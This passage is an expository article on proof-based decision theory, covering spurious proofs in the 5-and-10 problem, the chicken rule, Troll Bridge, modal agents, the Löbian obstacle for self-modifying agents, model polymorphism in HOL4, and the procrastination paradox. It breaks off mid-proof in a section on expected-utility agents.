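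Being able to prove what others will do can also be a handicap. In a game from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A human who has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

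### What a proof establishes about models

By the completeness theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then E() = o" exactly when this sentence is true in every model of Peano arithmetic. Line 3 of the algorithm therefore tests every model, although the agent never lists the models or gives them weights. The test fails if the sentence is false in even one model. *Nonstandard Models of Arithmetic* (2019) describes a famous example, the Paris–Harrington theorem. Standard set theory proves a fairly simple statement of combinatorics, but the statement is false in a nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic does not prove it. If the payment for an action depended on that statement, an agent limited to Peano arithmetic could not prove that it would be paid.

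Within the theory, "A()" is a name for whatever the program returns. A commenter on Nesov's follow-up post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, recommends distinguishing such a name from what an interpretation assigns to it. In the standard model, "A()" refers to the action the agent actually takes, but if the agent cannot prove which action it will take, "A()" may refer to a different action in another model.

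In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and it is then called vacuously true. If the agent really takes 10, then "if A() = 5, then the moon is made of cheese" is true in the standard model, as is every other conditional about taking 5. If Peano arithmetic proves the sensible conditionals about an untaken action and not the silly ones, this is only because there are nonstandard models in which the agent takes that action and the silly ones are false.

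When no model of the theory contains the action, the theory proves every conditional that begins with it, however absurd. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of using their procedure to advise a program that always returns Low. The possible actions are High, Med and Low, with outcomes 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

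### The choice between 5 and 10

A program that always returns Low is hardly an agent, so one might dismiss this case. The 5-and-10 problem produces the same error in a program that seems to deliberate. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it receives whichever it takes. Suppose that its program looks for proofs of sentences of this form:

The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.

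The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. This looks safe, since 10 is the default and only a proof that 5 is better can change it. Now let P be the sentence "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves P. The agent finds the proof and, since 5 is more than 0, takes 5.
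2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take 10, so the second half is vacuously true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the code of the agent and of the world, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out.
4. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it proves P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes 5.

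Researchers call this a spurious proof, although it contains no error. Once P is provable, Peano arithmetic also proves that the agent takes 5. "I take 10" is then false in every model, so both "if I take 10, I get 0" and "if I take 10, I get 10" are provable. The program takes 5 because it searches only for a proof that favors 5 and finds one.

In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader objected that people reason about their own actions and choose the 10 without difficulty. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the 10 may well have absurd beliefs about what would have happened if they had taken the 5, such as that they would have to be blind. These beliefs do no harm to a person who takes the 10. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the 10 instead, and it keeps the agent from taking the 10.

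Another reader suggested making the agent slightly random so that no action was ever impossible. Garrabrant answered that the agent would have to take each action now and then, since uncertainty alone would not be enough. Some of those actions, such as switching itself off, can't be reversed. Slepnev had met the same suggestion in an earlier discussion and saw that copies of the agent would also have to make their random choices together for the method to work as intended.

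### Taking any action that one can prove one will not take

Slepnev's post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives a different repair, which he credits to Nesov and himself. U() is the program that computes the agent's payoff, and the agent again has the source code of both U() and itself.

1. If the theory proves "A() is not a" for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a number u such that the theory proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is no such number for some action, give up.
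3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is known as the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. It breaks the argument in the 5-and-10 problem at the point where the agent finds a proof of P and takes 5. The theory proves "if I take 10, I get 10" from the code of the world. If it also proved P, it would prove that the agent does not take 10, because the agent cannot get both 0 and 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take 10. A proof of P therefore no longer leads to the action that makes P true, so the argument can no longer use Löb's theorem to prove P.

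Slepnev uses the same reasoning to show that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The theory proves from the code of U() alone that one box yields $1,000,000 and both boxes yield $1,000. If it also proved that one box yields $42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box. The agent would then take one box, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. So if the theory proves only true statements, it proves only one payoff for each action, and the agent compares the correct payoffs.

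The post originally said that such a proof would make the theory inconsistent, but Slepnev changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. A theory is unsound if it proves something false about the ordinary numbers, which it can do without contradicting itself. The comments show that if the theory is consistent, it cannot rule out the action that the agent tests first. If it proved "A() is not a" for this action, it could verify that the proof existed and that the agent would therefore take a, so it would also prove "A() is a". Consistency is not enough for the action tested second, because the argument shows only that the theory would prove its own inconsistency, which a consistent theory can do but a sound one can't.

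A sound theory therefore never proves that the agent won't take a particular action, so by the completeness theorem the agent takes each action in at least one model. A reader of the post thought this might solve an old problem about counterfactuals, because it gives a consistent theory of what would happen under each action, including those the agent doesn't take.

The search order in Soares and Fallenstein's procedure acts as a version of the chicken rule. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent would not take a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, and the procedure looks for proofs of the best outcome first. It would therefore return a, unless it had already found another action that leads to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein take this argument from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and conclude that the procedure finds the best provable outcome when it reasons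 about itself, even though it can give bad advice to a program that always returns Low.

The halting oracle is harder to do without here than in the original procedure, because Slepnev's agent has to establish that no proof of "A() is not a" exists, and a search of limited length can't do that. An earlier version of the agent limited proof length, but Slepnev disliked having an arbitrary number in the program that was unrelated to the problem. Garrabrant points out another difficulty for practical theorem provers, which is that the chicken rule assumes the agent has all the consequences of whatever it has proved. A real prover might prove "I take 5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take 5". The rule would not catch the longer sentence, so the circular argument could use it.

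### Where the untaken actions occur

Suppose the repaired agent faces the 5-and-10 problem and tests 5 first. It takes 10, so it takes 10 in the standard model, and every model in which it takes 5 is nonstandard.

The agent has the same code in those models, so there must be something in them that triggers it to take 5. Comparing payoffs can't, because the payoffs are 5 and 10. The only way is for the chicken rule to apply, which means that some extra element of the model passes the arithmetical test for coding a proof of "A() is not 5". Peano arithmetic proves that if there is such a proof, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. So in every model in which the agent takes 5, the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is true. (If the agent tests 10 first, the models in which it takes 5 are slightly less odd. In them, Peano arithmetic is consistent but proves that it is not.)

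An agent that wants to know what would happen if it took 5 is thus consulting nonstandard models of arithmetic. This does no harm in this problem, because the payoff depends only on which note the agent takes, not on proofs. The part of the model that determines the payoff behaves normally, so taking 5 yields 5 as it would in any other model, and the agent gets the right answer.

### Troll Bridge

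A world whose payoffs depend on proofs can exploit the odd models. Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits all its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

| Action | Peano arithmetic consistent | Peano arithmetic inconsistent |
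|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an agent that crossed would get 10. Now let the agent use Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, with outcomes 10, 0 and −10, testing "cross" before "stay". Let Q be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason inside Peano arithmetic as follows:

1. Suppose that Q is provable and that I cross.
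2. My program crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0. Either of these contradicts Q unless I don't cross, so "I do not cross" is provable.
3. Anything follows from crossing if I provably don't cross, so "if I cross, I get 10" is provable. My program crosses when that sentence is provable, so "I cross" is provable too. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
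4. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent also proves that staying yields 0, so it stays. Its proof that crossing yields −10 isn't vacuous, unlike the spurious proof about the 10-dollar note, because the agent does cross in some models. In the nonstandard models in which "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is true, every sentence counts as provable, so the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, uses such a model to establish the bad outcome. The test of every model has worked as intended, because the agent gets −10 in every model in which it crosses, but none of these is the standard model.

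Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge. Demski does not object to the decision to stay, because a proof-based agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent and so has no proof that the bridge is safe.

Several readers defended the agent. One argued that if it crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, so it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski allowed that this is not obviously mad, but he thought an agent should evaluate an action without first assuming that only a fool would take it. He imagined a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only weak players endanger their queens, that a weak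 player would bungle the next four moves, and that the sacrifice will therefore fail. Demski later conceded that a poor move can be real evidence of poor play to come, but he still thought it circular to call a move bad only because making it would be evidence of later mistakes. He could see himself accepting the agent's reasoning in the version with proofs.

He rejected it in a version with probabilities. Here the agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can refute. If crossing has probability 0, the agent crosses, which is the chicken rule in another form. If staying has probability 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that crossing had probability 0. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. Its expected payoff is then −10, which is worse than staying,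 so the agent would cross only if crossing had probability 0, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10.

This agent could weigh a small risk against a large gain, but the proof prevents it from doing so. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would refuse to cross for a gain of 10, however unlikely it thought the explosion was before it found the proof. One reader replied that an agent that was 99% sure of its own consistency would cross. Demski answered that the agent accepts proofs, so it would lose that confidence once it found this one. He reports that even an agent based on logical induction that explores at random may cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing.

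Another objection is that the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the code, such as what the agent does in a tie. Demski responds by adjusting the troll to punish whatever the new code does by default. This saves the argument but strengthens the complaint that the problem is unfair because the troll is tailored to the agent. Supporters of proof-based decision theory have told him that it makes perfect sense for the agent to regard its action as controlling the consistency of arithmetic in this case. He agrees that the dispute depends on whether this view makes sense.

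Troll Bridge is arguably an unfair test of performance, since few environments will ever depend on whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. The complaint is weaker against its use as a test of counterfactuals, because the agent's belief about crossing is wrong by any ordinary standard, and the models that the chicken rule relies on cause the error. Dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common.

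### Modal agents

For a restricted class of agents, called modal agents, a short row of worlds can replace nonstandard models, which are infinite and hard to picture. A modal agent's choice depends only on which sentences about its action and payoff are provable, and those sentences may themselves mention provability. Provability logic, a branch of modal logic, deals with such sentences. Its formulas can be evaluated in finite Kripke frames, which are collections of worlds that specify which worlds can "see" which others.

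For an agent and a world program with no outside inputs, the worlds can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. "X is provable" is true at a world if X is true at every lower-numbered world. There are no worlds below world 0, so every sentence is provable there, including contradictions. World 0 represents the models in which Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. No contradiction is provable at world 1 or above.

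The agent's action at each world depends only on what happens at the worlds below it, so anyone can work out the table from left to right:

| Problem and agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-and-10, no chicken rule | takes 5 | takes 5 | takes 5 | takes 5 |
| 5-and-10, chicken rule, testing 5 first | takes 5 | takes 10 | takes 10 | takes 10 |
| Troll Bridge, best outcome first | crosses, gets −10 | stays, gets 0 | stays, gets 0 | stays, gets 0 |

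Without the chicken rule, the agent takes 5 at world 0 because everything is provable there, including the sentence P that favours 5. P is then true at world 0, which makes it provable at world 1, so the agent takes 5 there too. The same reasoning applies at each higher world, so the agent never takes the other action.

With the rule, the agent at world 0 takes 5 because "I do not take 5" is provable there. That sentence is not provable at world 1, since it is false at world 0. But "I do not take 10" is true at world 0, so it is provable at world 1, and the agent takes 10. From world 2 onwards neither sentence is provable, so the agent compares the payoffs and takes 10.

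In Troll Bridge, the agent crosses only at world 0, where the bridge explodes. "If I cross, I get 10" is false there, so it is not provable at any higher world, and the agent does not cross at any of them. If it did cross at world 1 or above, it would get 10.

The truth values along the row always stop changing eventually. Each world sees every world that the previous one sees, plus one more, so a sentence of the form "X is provable" can change from true to false along the row but never back. An agent's code contains finitely many such sentences, so only finitely many changes are possible. Once all of these sentences have the same values at two consecutive worlds, they keep those values at every later world. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the action the agent takes from that point on is also the one it takes in the standard model. An ordinary computer can therefore find this action without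 searching for proofs or consulting an oracle. The method works only when the world program also consists only of actions, payoffs and claims about provability, as it does in both of these problems.

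## Trusting a successor by reasoning about every model of a given kind

The agents in the 5-and-10 problem and Troll Bridge reason about their own next action. An agent that can rewrite its code or build another agent also has to reason about actions that nobody has chosen yet. Its successor (a later version of itself or a new agent it builds) is most useful if it can find plans that the present agent can't, so the present agent can't check those plans in advance. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call the rule that any account of trust between agents must allow for this the Vingean Principle. The present agent therefore has to rely on general reasoning about how its successor makes decisions.

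In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that approve very similar successors, which approve similar successors of their own, so that the design and its goals repeat like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that an agent runs a chemical plant and takes an action only if Peano arithmetic proves that the action is safe. (As with the ball and the two chutes, a sentence of arithmetic can encode a claim about a machine.) The agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that it is safe. The natural argument has four steps:

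1. The successor's code lets it take an action b only after it has found a proof of "b is safe".
2. So if the successor takes b, "b is safe" is provable.
3. If "b is safe" is provable, then b is safe.
4. So whatever the successor does is safe.

Peano arithmetic can establish the first two steps from the code. The third step has to hold for every b, because the agent does not know which action the successor will take. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves the third step for a particular b only if it proves "b is safe" outright. So the agent can complete the argument only if it can prove that every possible action is safe, including opening all the valves at once. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

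The third step fails in some nonstandard models, even though it looks too obvious to need a proof and is true of the ordinary numbers. In those models, "opening all the valves is safe" is false but has a spurious proof, which is enough to block the argument.

If the agent worked out the successor's action in advance, it could prove that action was safe, but it would then have done the successor's work itself. Oddly, the agent acts on a proof it finds itself but refuses to let an identical machine act on the same proof.

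### A weaker theory for each successor

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is right. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 with an extra axiom for every sentence P, "if T0 proves P, then P". Let T2 be T1 with the corresponding axioms about what T1 proves. Three agents can then form a chain:

| Agent | Theory | Proves that T0 is consistent | Proves that T1 is consistent | Can approve a successor that uses |
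|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | T2 | yes | yes | T1 |
| Second | T1 | yes | no | T0 |
| Third | T0 | no | no | only something weaker than T0 |

The first agent can complete the four-step argument about the second, because T2 contains the third step as an axiom. The second agent can do the same for the third. Each agent knows less than the one before. For example, suppose a valve opens if a computer ever finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The first two agents can prove that the valve will stay shut, but the third can't. If the computer looks for contradictions in T1 instead, only the first agent can prove that the valve will stay shut.

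The lost theorems may not matter much, since running a chemical plant rarely depends on the consistency of arithmetic. The fixed length of the chain is a more practical problem. An agent that starts with T100 gets down to Peano arithmetic after 100 successors, and even an update that only corrects a spelling mistake uses up one of them.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, describes a design called Marcello's Waterfall that allows an infinite chain of agents. Each agent still has to change its theory when it hands over to the next. The chain also has a worse fault, the procrastination paradox, described below.

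### Parametric polymorphism

The tiling-agents work also contains a design in which every agent uses the same theory. This design, parametric polymorphism, adds a constant κ to the language of arithmetic. κ stands for a number, but the axioms do not specify which. In one formulation, the theory Tκ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence P(κ), the axiom

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1).

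When Tκ proves something about κ, an agent may conclude that it is true of κ − 1. For example, if Tκ proves "the plant is safe for κ days" and κ is greater than 0, the agent may conclude that the plant is safe for κ − 1 days. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is about κ − 1 rather than κ.

Tκ is consistent even though its new axioms refer to Tκ itself, which can be shown by checking the intended models one number at a time. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because they apply only if κ > 0, so the ordinary numbers with κ = 0 are a model of Tκ. Everything that Tκ proves is therefore true when κ is 0. This is exactly what the new axioms require when κ is 1, so the ordinary numbers with κ = 1 are also a model. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on through all the numbers, so every theorem of Tκ is true whichever ordinary number κ is.

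To use the theory, an agent needs a claim about safety that counts updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with the versions that it and its successors approve, behaves safely through t updates. Each version approves a new version v only if Tκ proves Safe(κ, v). The first version, v0, can then be proved safe as follows:

1. If κ = 0, there are no updates to consider, and it is enough that v0 itself behaves safely. Anyone can try to prove this from its code.
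2. If κ > 0, v0 may install some new version v, but only if Tκ proves Safe(κ, v).
3. By the new axioms, Safe(κ − 1, v) is then true.
4. One update to reach v and κ − 1 updates after it make κ updates, so Safe(κ, v0) is true.

Tκ can carry out this argument, so v0 meets the standard it sets for its successors. This means v0 can approve an exact copy of itself, and the copy can approve another.

The objection is that mathematical strength still declines, although the axioms stay the same. Tκ with the added assumption κ = 5 proves that Tκ with κ = 4 is consistent. If the theory with κ = 4 were inconsistent, Tκ would prove "κ is not 4", and the new axioms would turn this into "κ − 1 is not 4", which is false when κ is 5. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory with κ = 4 can't prove its own consistency. An agent that takes κ to be 5 can rely on its successor's proofs about κ only as proofs about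 4, so the chain of ever weaker theories remains. However, nobody has to choose the chain's length in advance or rewrite the axioms at each update.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports a similar complaint from Yudkowsky, that an agent of this kind can trust its future self only because that self is in the future. The agent still wants its successors to differ from it, but only in the way that time makes them differ anyway.

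### A model of higher-order logic inside itself

Parametric polymorphism later became known as model polymorphism. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the idea in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They constructed models and proved theorems about them instead of using a constant with an unknown value.

Higher-order logic (HOL) lets "for all" range over functions and properties as well as individual things. Every expression has a type, such as number, truth value, or function from numbers to numbers. Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish two copies of the logic. They prove their theorems in outer HOL. Those theorems are about inner HOL, whose formulas are data, like sentences in quotation marks.

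Proving in outer HOL that inner formulas are true requires first defining what those formulas mean. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a type μ whose elements behave like sets. For example, two sets with the same members are identical, and every set has a set of all its subsets. Each inner type then refers to a set in μ, and each inner expression refers to an element of μ. A function is a set of pairs, so the function that returns 7 for both truth values is {(True, 7), (False, 7)}.

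Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, that the rules of HOL are sound. In MIRI's summary, whatever is provable in HOL is true in all models of HOL.

### How a sentence keeps its meaning

A sentence that is true in every inner model is not automatically true in the outer logic. The sentences about sprinters were true of runners and also of the numbers 3, 4 and 5. Similarly, "Suc", the name for the step from a number to the next, is only a name in inner HOL, and a model may interpret it unexpectedly. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore build one model, which they call reflective, in which every name in the sentence has the same meaning as in the outer logic.

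The construction starts with a function that gives each outer object a stand-in in μ. The function must give different objects different stand-ins, and the stand-ins for all objects of a given type must form a set in μ. Beyond that, the choice is arbitrary. Each stand-in carries a tag for its object's type, so a number and a list never share a stand-in.

The program then goes through the definitions in the order the user made them in outer HOL. For each new name, it makes the model interpret the inner name as the stand-in for the outer object. The model satisfies the inner definitions because the corresponding outer definitions are true.

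Finally, the program proves that the two meanings of an expression match. For "Suc x", it produces a theorem that the meaning of the inner expression is the stand-in for the number after x. It builds this theorem from the smallest parts up, using a rule to combine a theorem about "x" with a theorem about "Suc". When the expression is a complete sentence, its meaning in the model is "True" exactly when the sentence is true outside it.

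Fallenstein and Kumar's simple example is the sentence "0 is not the successor of any number", in the arithmetical sense of "successor". The argument is:

1. Suppose that inner HOL proves the sentence.
2. By soundness, the sentence is true in every model of inner HOL, including the reflective one.
3. In that model, "0", "successor" and "number" refer to the stand-ins for what they mean outside.
4. So 0 is not the successor of any number.

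This method isn't needed to learn that fact about 0, but it also works for false sentences, such as "1 is not the successor of any number". The result is still "if inner HOL proves it, then it is true". Since the sentence is false, this amounts to a proof that inner HOL does not prove it. Löb's theorem would rule this out if outer HOL used no more assumptions than inner HOL, but outer HOL also assumes that a suitable μ exists.

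### The assumption about infinite sizes

By Gödel's second theorem, some extra assumption is unavoidable. Fallenstein and Kumar use one that set theorists already study, the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. A cardinal measures the size of a set. A strongly inaccessible one has three properties:

- It is uncountable, which means larger than the set of ordinary numbers.
- It is larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set.
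- Nobody can reach it by taking the union of smaller sets, if the number of these sets is also smaller.

The size of the set of natural numbers has the last two properties, because a finite set has finitely many subsets and the union of finitely many finite sets is finite. A strongly inaccessible cardinal can't be reached from smaller infinite sizes, much as infinity can't be reached from finite ones.

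Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that if μ has such a size and is larger than HOL's basic infinite type, the type of individuals, then there is a membership relation that makes μ's elements behave like sets. They acknowledge that a model of HOL doesn't require μ to be this large. They chose this size to build confidence in their set-theoretic axioms by showing that they follow from a standard assumption.

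μ can't contain stand-ins for all its own elements, so the method does not apply to sentences that mention μ.

### Updates that can approve further updates

Fallenstein and Kumar's motivating example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates cannot change the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, the designers need to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. A more flexible system would accept any update that comes with a proof of safety, even if the update changes the replacement mechanism. The new version may then accept updates on the same terms, so the proof of its safety must itself rely on the principle that what is provable is true.

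The method described so far does not allow this. Outer HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal, but a proof in inner HOL can't assume one. The designers could let the inner proof assume one, but then the outer argument would need two, and in general it would need n + 1 if the inner proof assumed n.

Model polymorphism turns this count into a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar define a condition LCA(t), which roughly says that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one above another. More exactly, LCA(0) says that the individuals fit inside μ, and LCA(t + 1) says that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset that satisfies LCA(t). With Safe(t, v) as before, the operating system installs a new version v only if inner HOL proves

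for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

The central theorem is that if inner HOL proves this about v, then for every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). The proof uses a possibly different model for each t, which Fallenstein and Kumar say is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from. If there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, the largest can serve as the universe of sets for a model of inner HOL in which LCA(t) is true. Everything inner HOL proves is true in that model, so Safe(t, v) is true there. Its terms mean the same thing inside and outside the model, so it is also true outside.

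Suppose the designers assume LCA(3) and want to show that the first version, v0, is safe through three updates. Then inner HOL has a model in which LCA(2) is true. If v0 installs v1, inner HOL has proved the required sentence about v1, so v1 is safe through two updates. The designers have already checked that v0 behaves safely until its first update, so v0 is safe through three updates. The proof about v1 can handle v1's own successor by repeating the argument with LCA(2) and a model in which LCA(1) is true.

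In general, LCA(t + 1) gives Safe(t, v1), and the update from v0 to v1 adds one, giving Safe(t + 1, v0). So v0 satisfies "for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v0)", the same condition it imposes on v1. This is why the proof has to cover every t. If v0 required a proof that assumed exactly two inaccessible cardinals, v1 would have to require a proof that assumed exactly one, and the requirement would change with each update.

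To conclude that v0 is safe through any number of updates, the designers must still assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a larger kind of cardinal with a great many inaccessible cardinals below it. This assumption is much stronger but not unusual in set theory. The agents never reach a last theory at some fixed update, but only because the designers assumed an unlimited supply of inaccessible cardinals at the start.

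### What HOL4 contains

The implementation has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. A user supplies a sentence and the definitions it depends on, and the program produces the theorem that if inner HOL proves the sentence, the sentence is true. It also produces the central theorem of model polymorphism for a predicate Safe(t, v), provided the predicate contains no type variables, which are placeholders for arbitrary types.

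Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system and left a working self-modifying system for future work, so HOL4 has checked only the principle that such a system would use. The idea predates 2015. According to MIRI, it passed peer review for a conference paper by Fallenstein and Soares in 2014.

The idea of updates that come with proofs has also returned in programming-language research. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and in large language models is a reason to revisit self-modifying programs. If every modification must come with a proof, it becomes possible to prove properties of the whole system. The Löbian obstacle need not arise as long as the proof checker stays fixed, but it returns if a modification may replace the checker and the new checker must be able to approve further replacements.

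### Reflection axioms that name no model

A designer could avoid the work with μ and stand-ins by adding "if P is provable, then P" as an axiom for every sentence P. Logicians call axioms of this form reflection principles, and both T1 and T2 contain them. Fallenstein and Kumar trace the idea to Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman, who started from a theory such as Peano arithmetic and repeatedly added reflection principles for all the theories so far, continuing after infinitely many steps. In a technical sense, such sequences prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

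The theorem prover Nuprl has a practical version of this. Its reflection rule lets a user infer P from "P is provable", but each use of the rule has a numbered level, and the proof of P may use the rule only at lower levels. The levels decrease for the same reason the inaccessible cardinals do, because Gödel's second theorem applies whether or not a reflection principle is stated in terms of models.

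Adding reflection axioms to Peano arithmetic rules out the models in which a spurious proof supports a false sentence, even though the axioms do not refer to models. The usual reason for accepting the axioms is also a belief about a model, since someone who thinks Peano arithmetic is true of the ordinary numbers will think its theorems are too. In Fallenstein and Kumar's version, that reason becomes part of the proof. The designer assumes that a large enough set exists, and the program derives each reflection principle from that assumption. The disadvantage is that the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal is a much stronger assumption than the reflection principles require.

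The difference matters when a system replaces its own proof checker. Milawa, another theorem prover, accepts a new checker if there is a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that a system with an explicit notion of truth could instead accept a new checker if there is a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. The new checker might then prove sentences that the old one couldn't. They had not yet compared the two requirements in practice.

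### The procrastination paradox

The Löbian obstacle gives an agent too little trust in its successors, but it can also have too much. Imagine a line of agents, one for each day, whose goal is that somebody presses a button. Any day will do. Each agent would rather leave the button to someone else, so it presses only if it can't prove that a later agent will. Suppose that each agent's theory says that whatever the next agent proves is true. Monday's agent can then reason about Tuesday's:

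1. If Tuesday's agent can't prove that a later agent will press the button, it will press the button itself.
2. If Tuesday's agent can prove this, it will leave the button alone. But what it proves is true, so a later agent will press it.
3. Either way, somebody presses the button after Monday.

Monday's agent therefore leaves the button alone. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and this repeats every day, so nobody ever presses it. Every agent has proved something false, so the theories are unsound. They can still be consistent, because "somebody will press the button eventually" does not contradict any finite record of days on which nobody did.

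This is the procrastination paradox, and *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that it affects Marcello's Waterfall. Its agents use a different theory each day, but the argument requires only that each theory supports the next and that the chain never ends. If the chain has only the three theories T2, T1 and T0, the third agent can't prove that any later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself.

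Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox because κ could be 0. Suppose an agent may leave the button alone only if Tκ proves that somebody will press it within κ days. If κ is 0, no days are left and the claim is false, so Tκ does not prove it and the agent presses the button at once. For a safety goal, the case κ = 0 is easy to prove, since nothing can go wrong in zero updates except through the present version. The design therefore lets an agent trust its successors to avoid harm, but not to do a job that the agent could do now. The workshop report describes this as trust on only a subset of the agent's goals. It also mentions the Consistency Waterfall, a modified waterfall that avoids the paradox.

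### Copies and notebooks

A design can avoid both the obstacle and the paradox and still leave strange gaps in what the agent trusts. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes an agent that runs out of memory and records its results in a notebook. One week it proves a difficult statement P and writes it down. The next week it reads the entry and concludes that it must have proved P, so P is provable. By Löb's theorem, it can't in general infer P from this, so it would have to prove P again.

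The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act on "P is provable", or on "it is provable that P is provable", as if it were P, without believing P. This solves the notebook problem but does not remove the Löbian obstacle. It also fails when an agent sees an exact copy of itself make the same difficult decision and wants to save time by copying the answer. The agent knows the copy must have had some proof of safety, but not how many layers of "it is provable that" the proof had. Model polymorphism does not help here either, because it lets the agent trust a copy's future decisions but not a copy's answer to the decision the agent faces now.

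A reader doubted that an agent should trust copies in this way. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take action a. The agent takes only safe actions, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it. It could reach the same conclusion about any action, however dangerous, because nobody checked whether the action was safe. The author then specified that the copy must have decided without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of copies must end somewhere.

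Unlike the waterfall approach, model polymorphism also lets an agent leave its own code as it is. Most logical agents with a strict safety requirement choose to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future. Waterfall agents avoid this by replacing themselves with slightly different versions, so they choose to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code.

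### Expected utility instead of proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport instead study agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their terms, an agent trusts its successor if it does not prefer to modify the successor when it has the chance. They use two versions of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.

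UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at the start. Suppose the environment is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. (Troll Bridge is unfair.) Then for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and earns just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice and never has to trust a later decision.

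UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it has to trust its later choices, and sometimes it shouldn't. For example, suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability p, the expected value is $10(1 − p) for green and $5p for red. It therefore presses red if p is above 2/3, even though pressing green twice pays more. An agent that can foresee such a mistake has a reason to modify itself.

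The main theorem therefore has to assume that such coordination failures do not occur. Suppose that the agent can do something now that forces a particular action later. The proof goes as follows:

1. In a fair environment, forcing the later action is worth the same as behaving identically now and then taking that action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later one.
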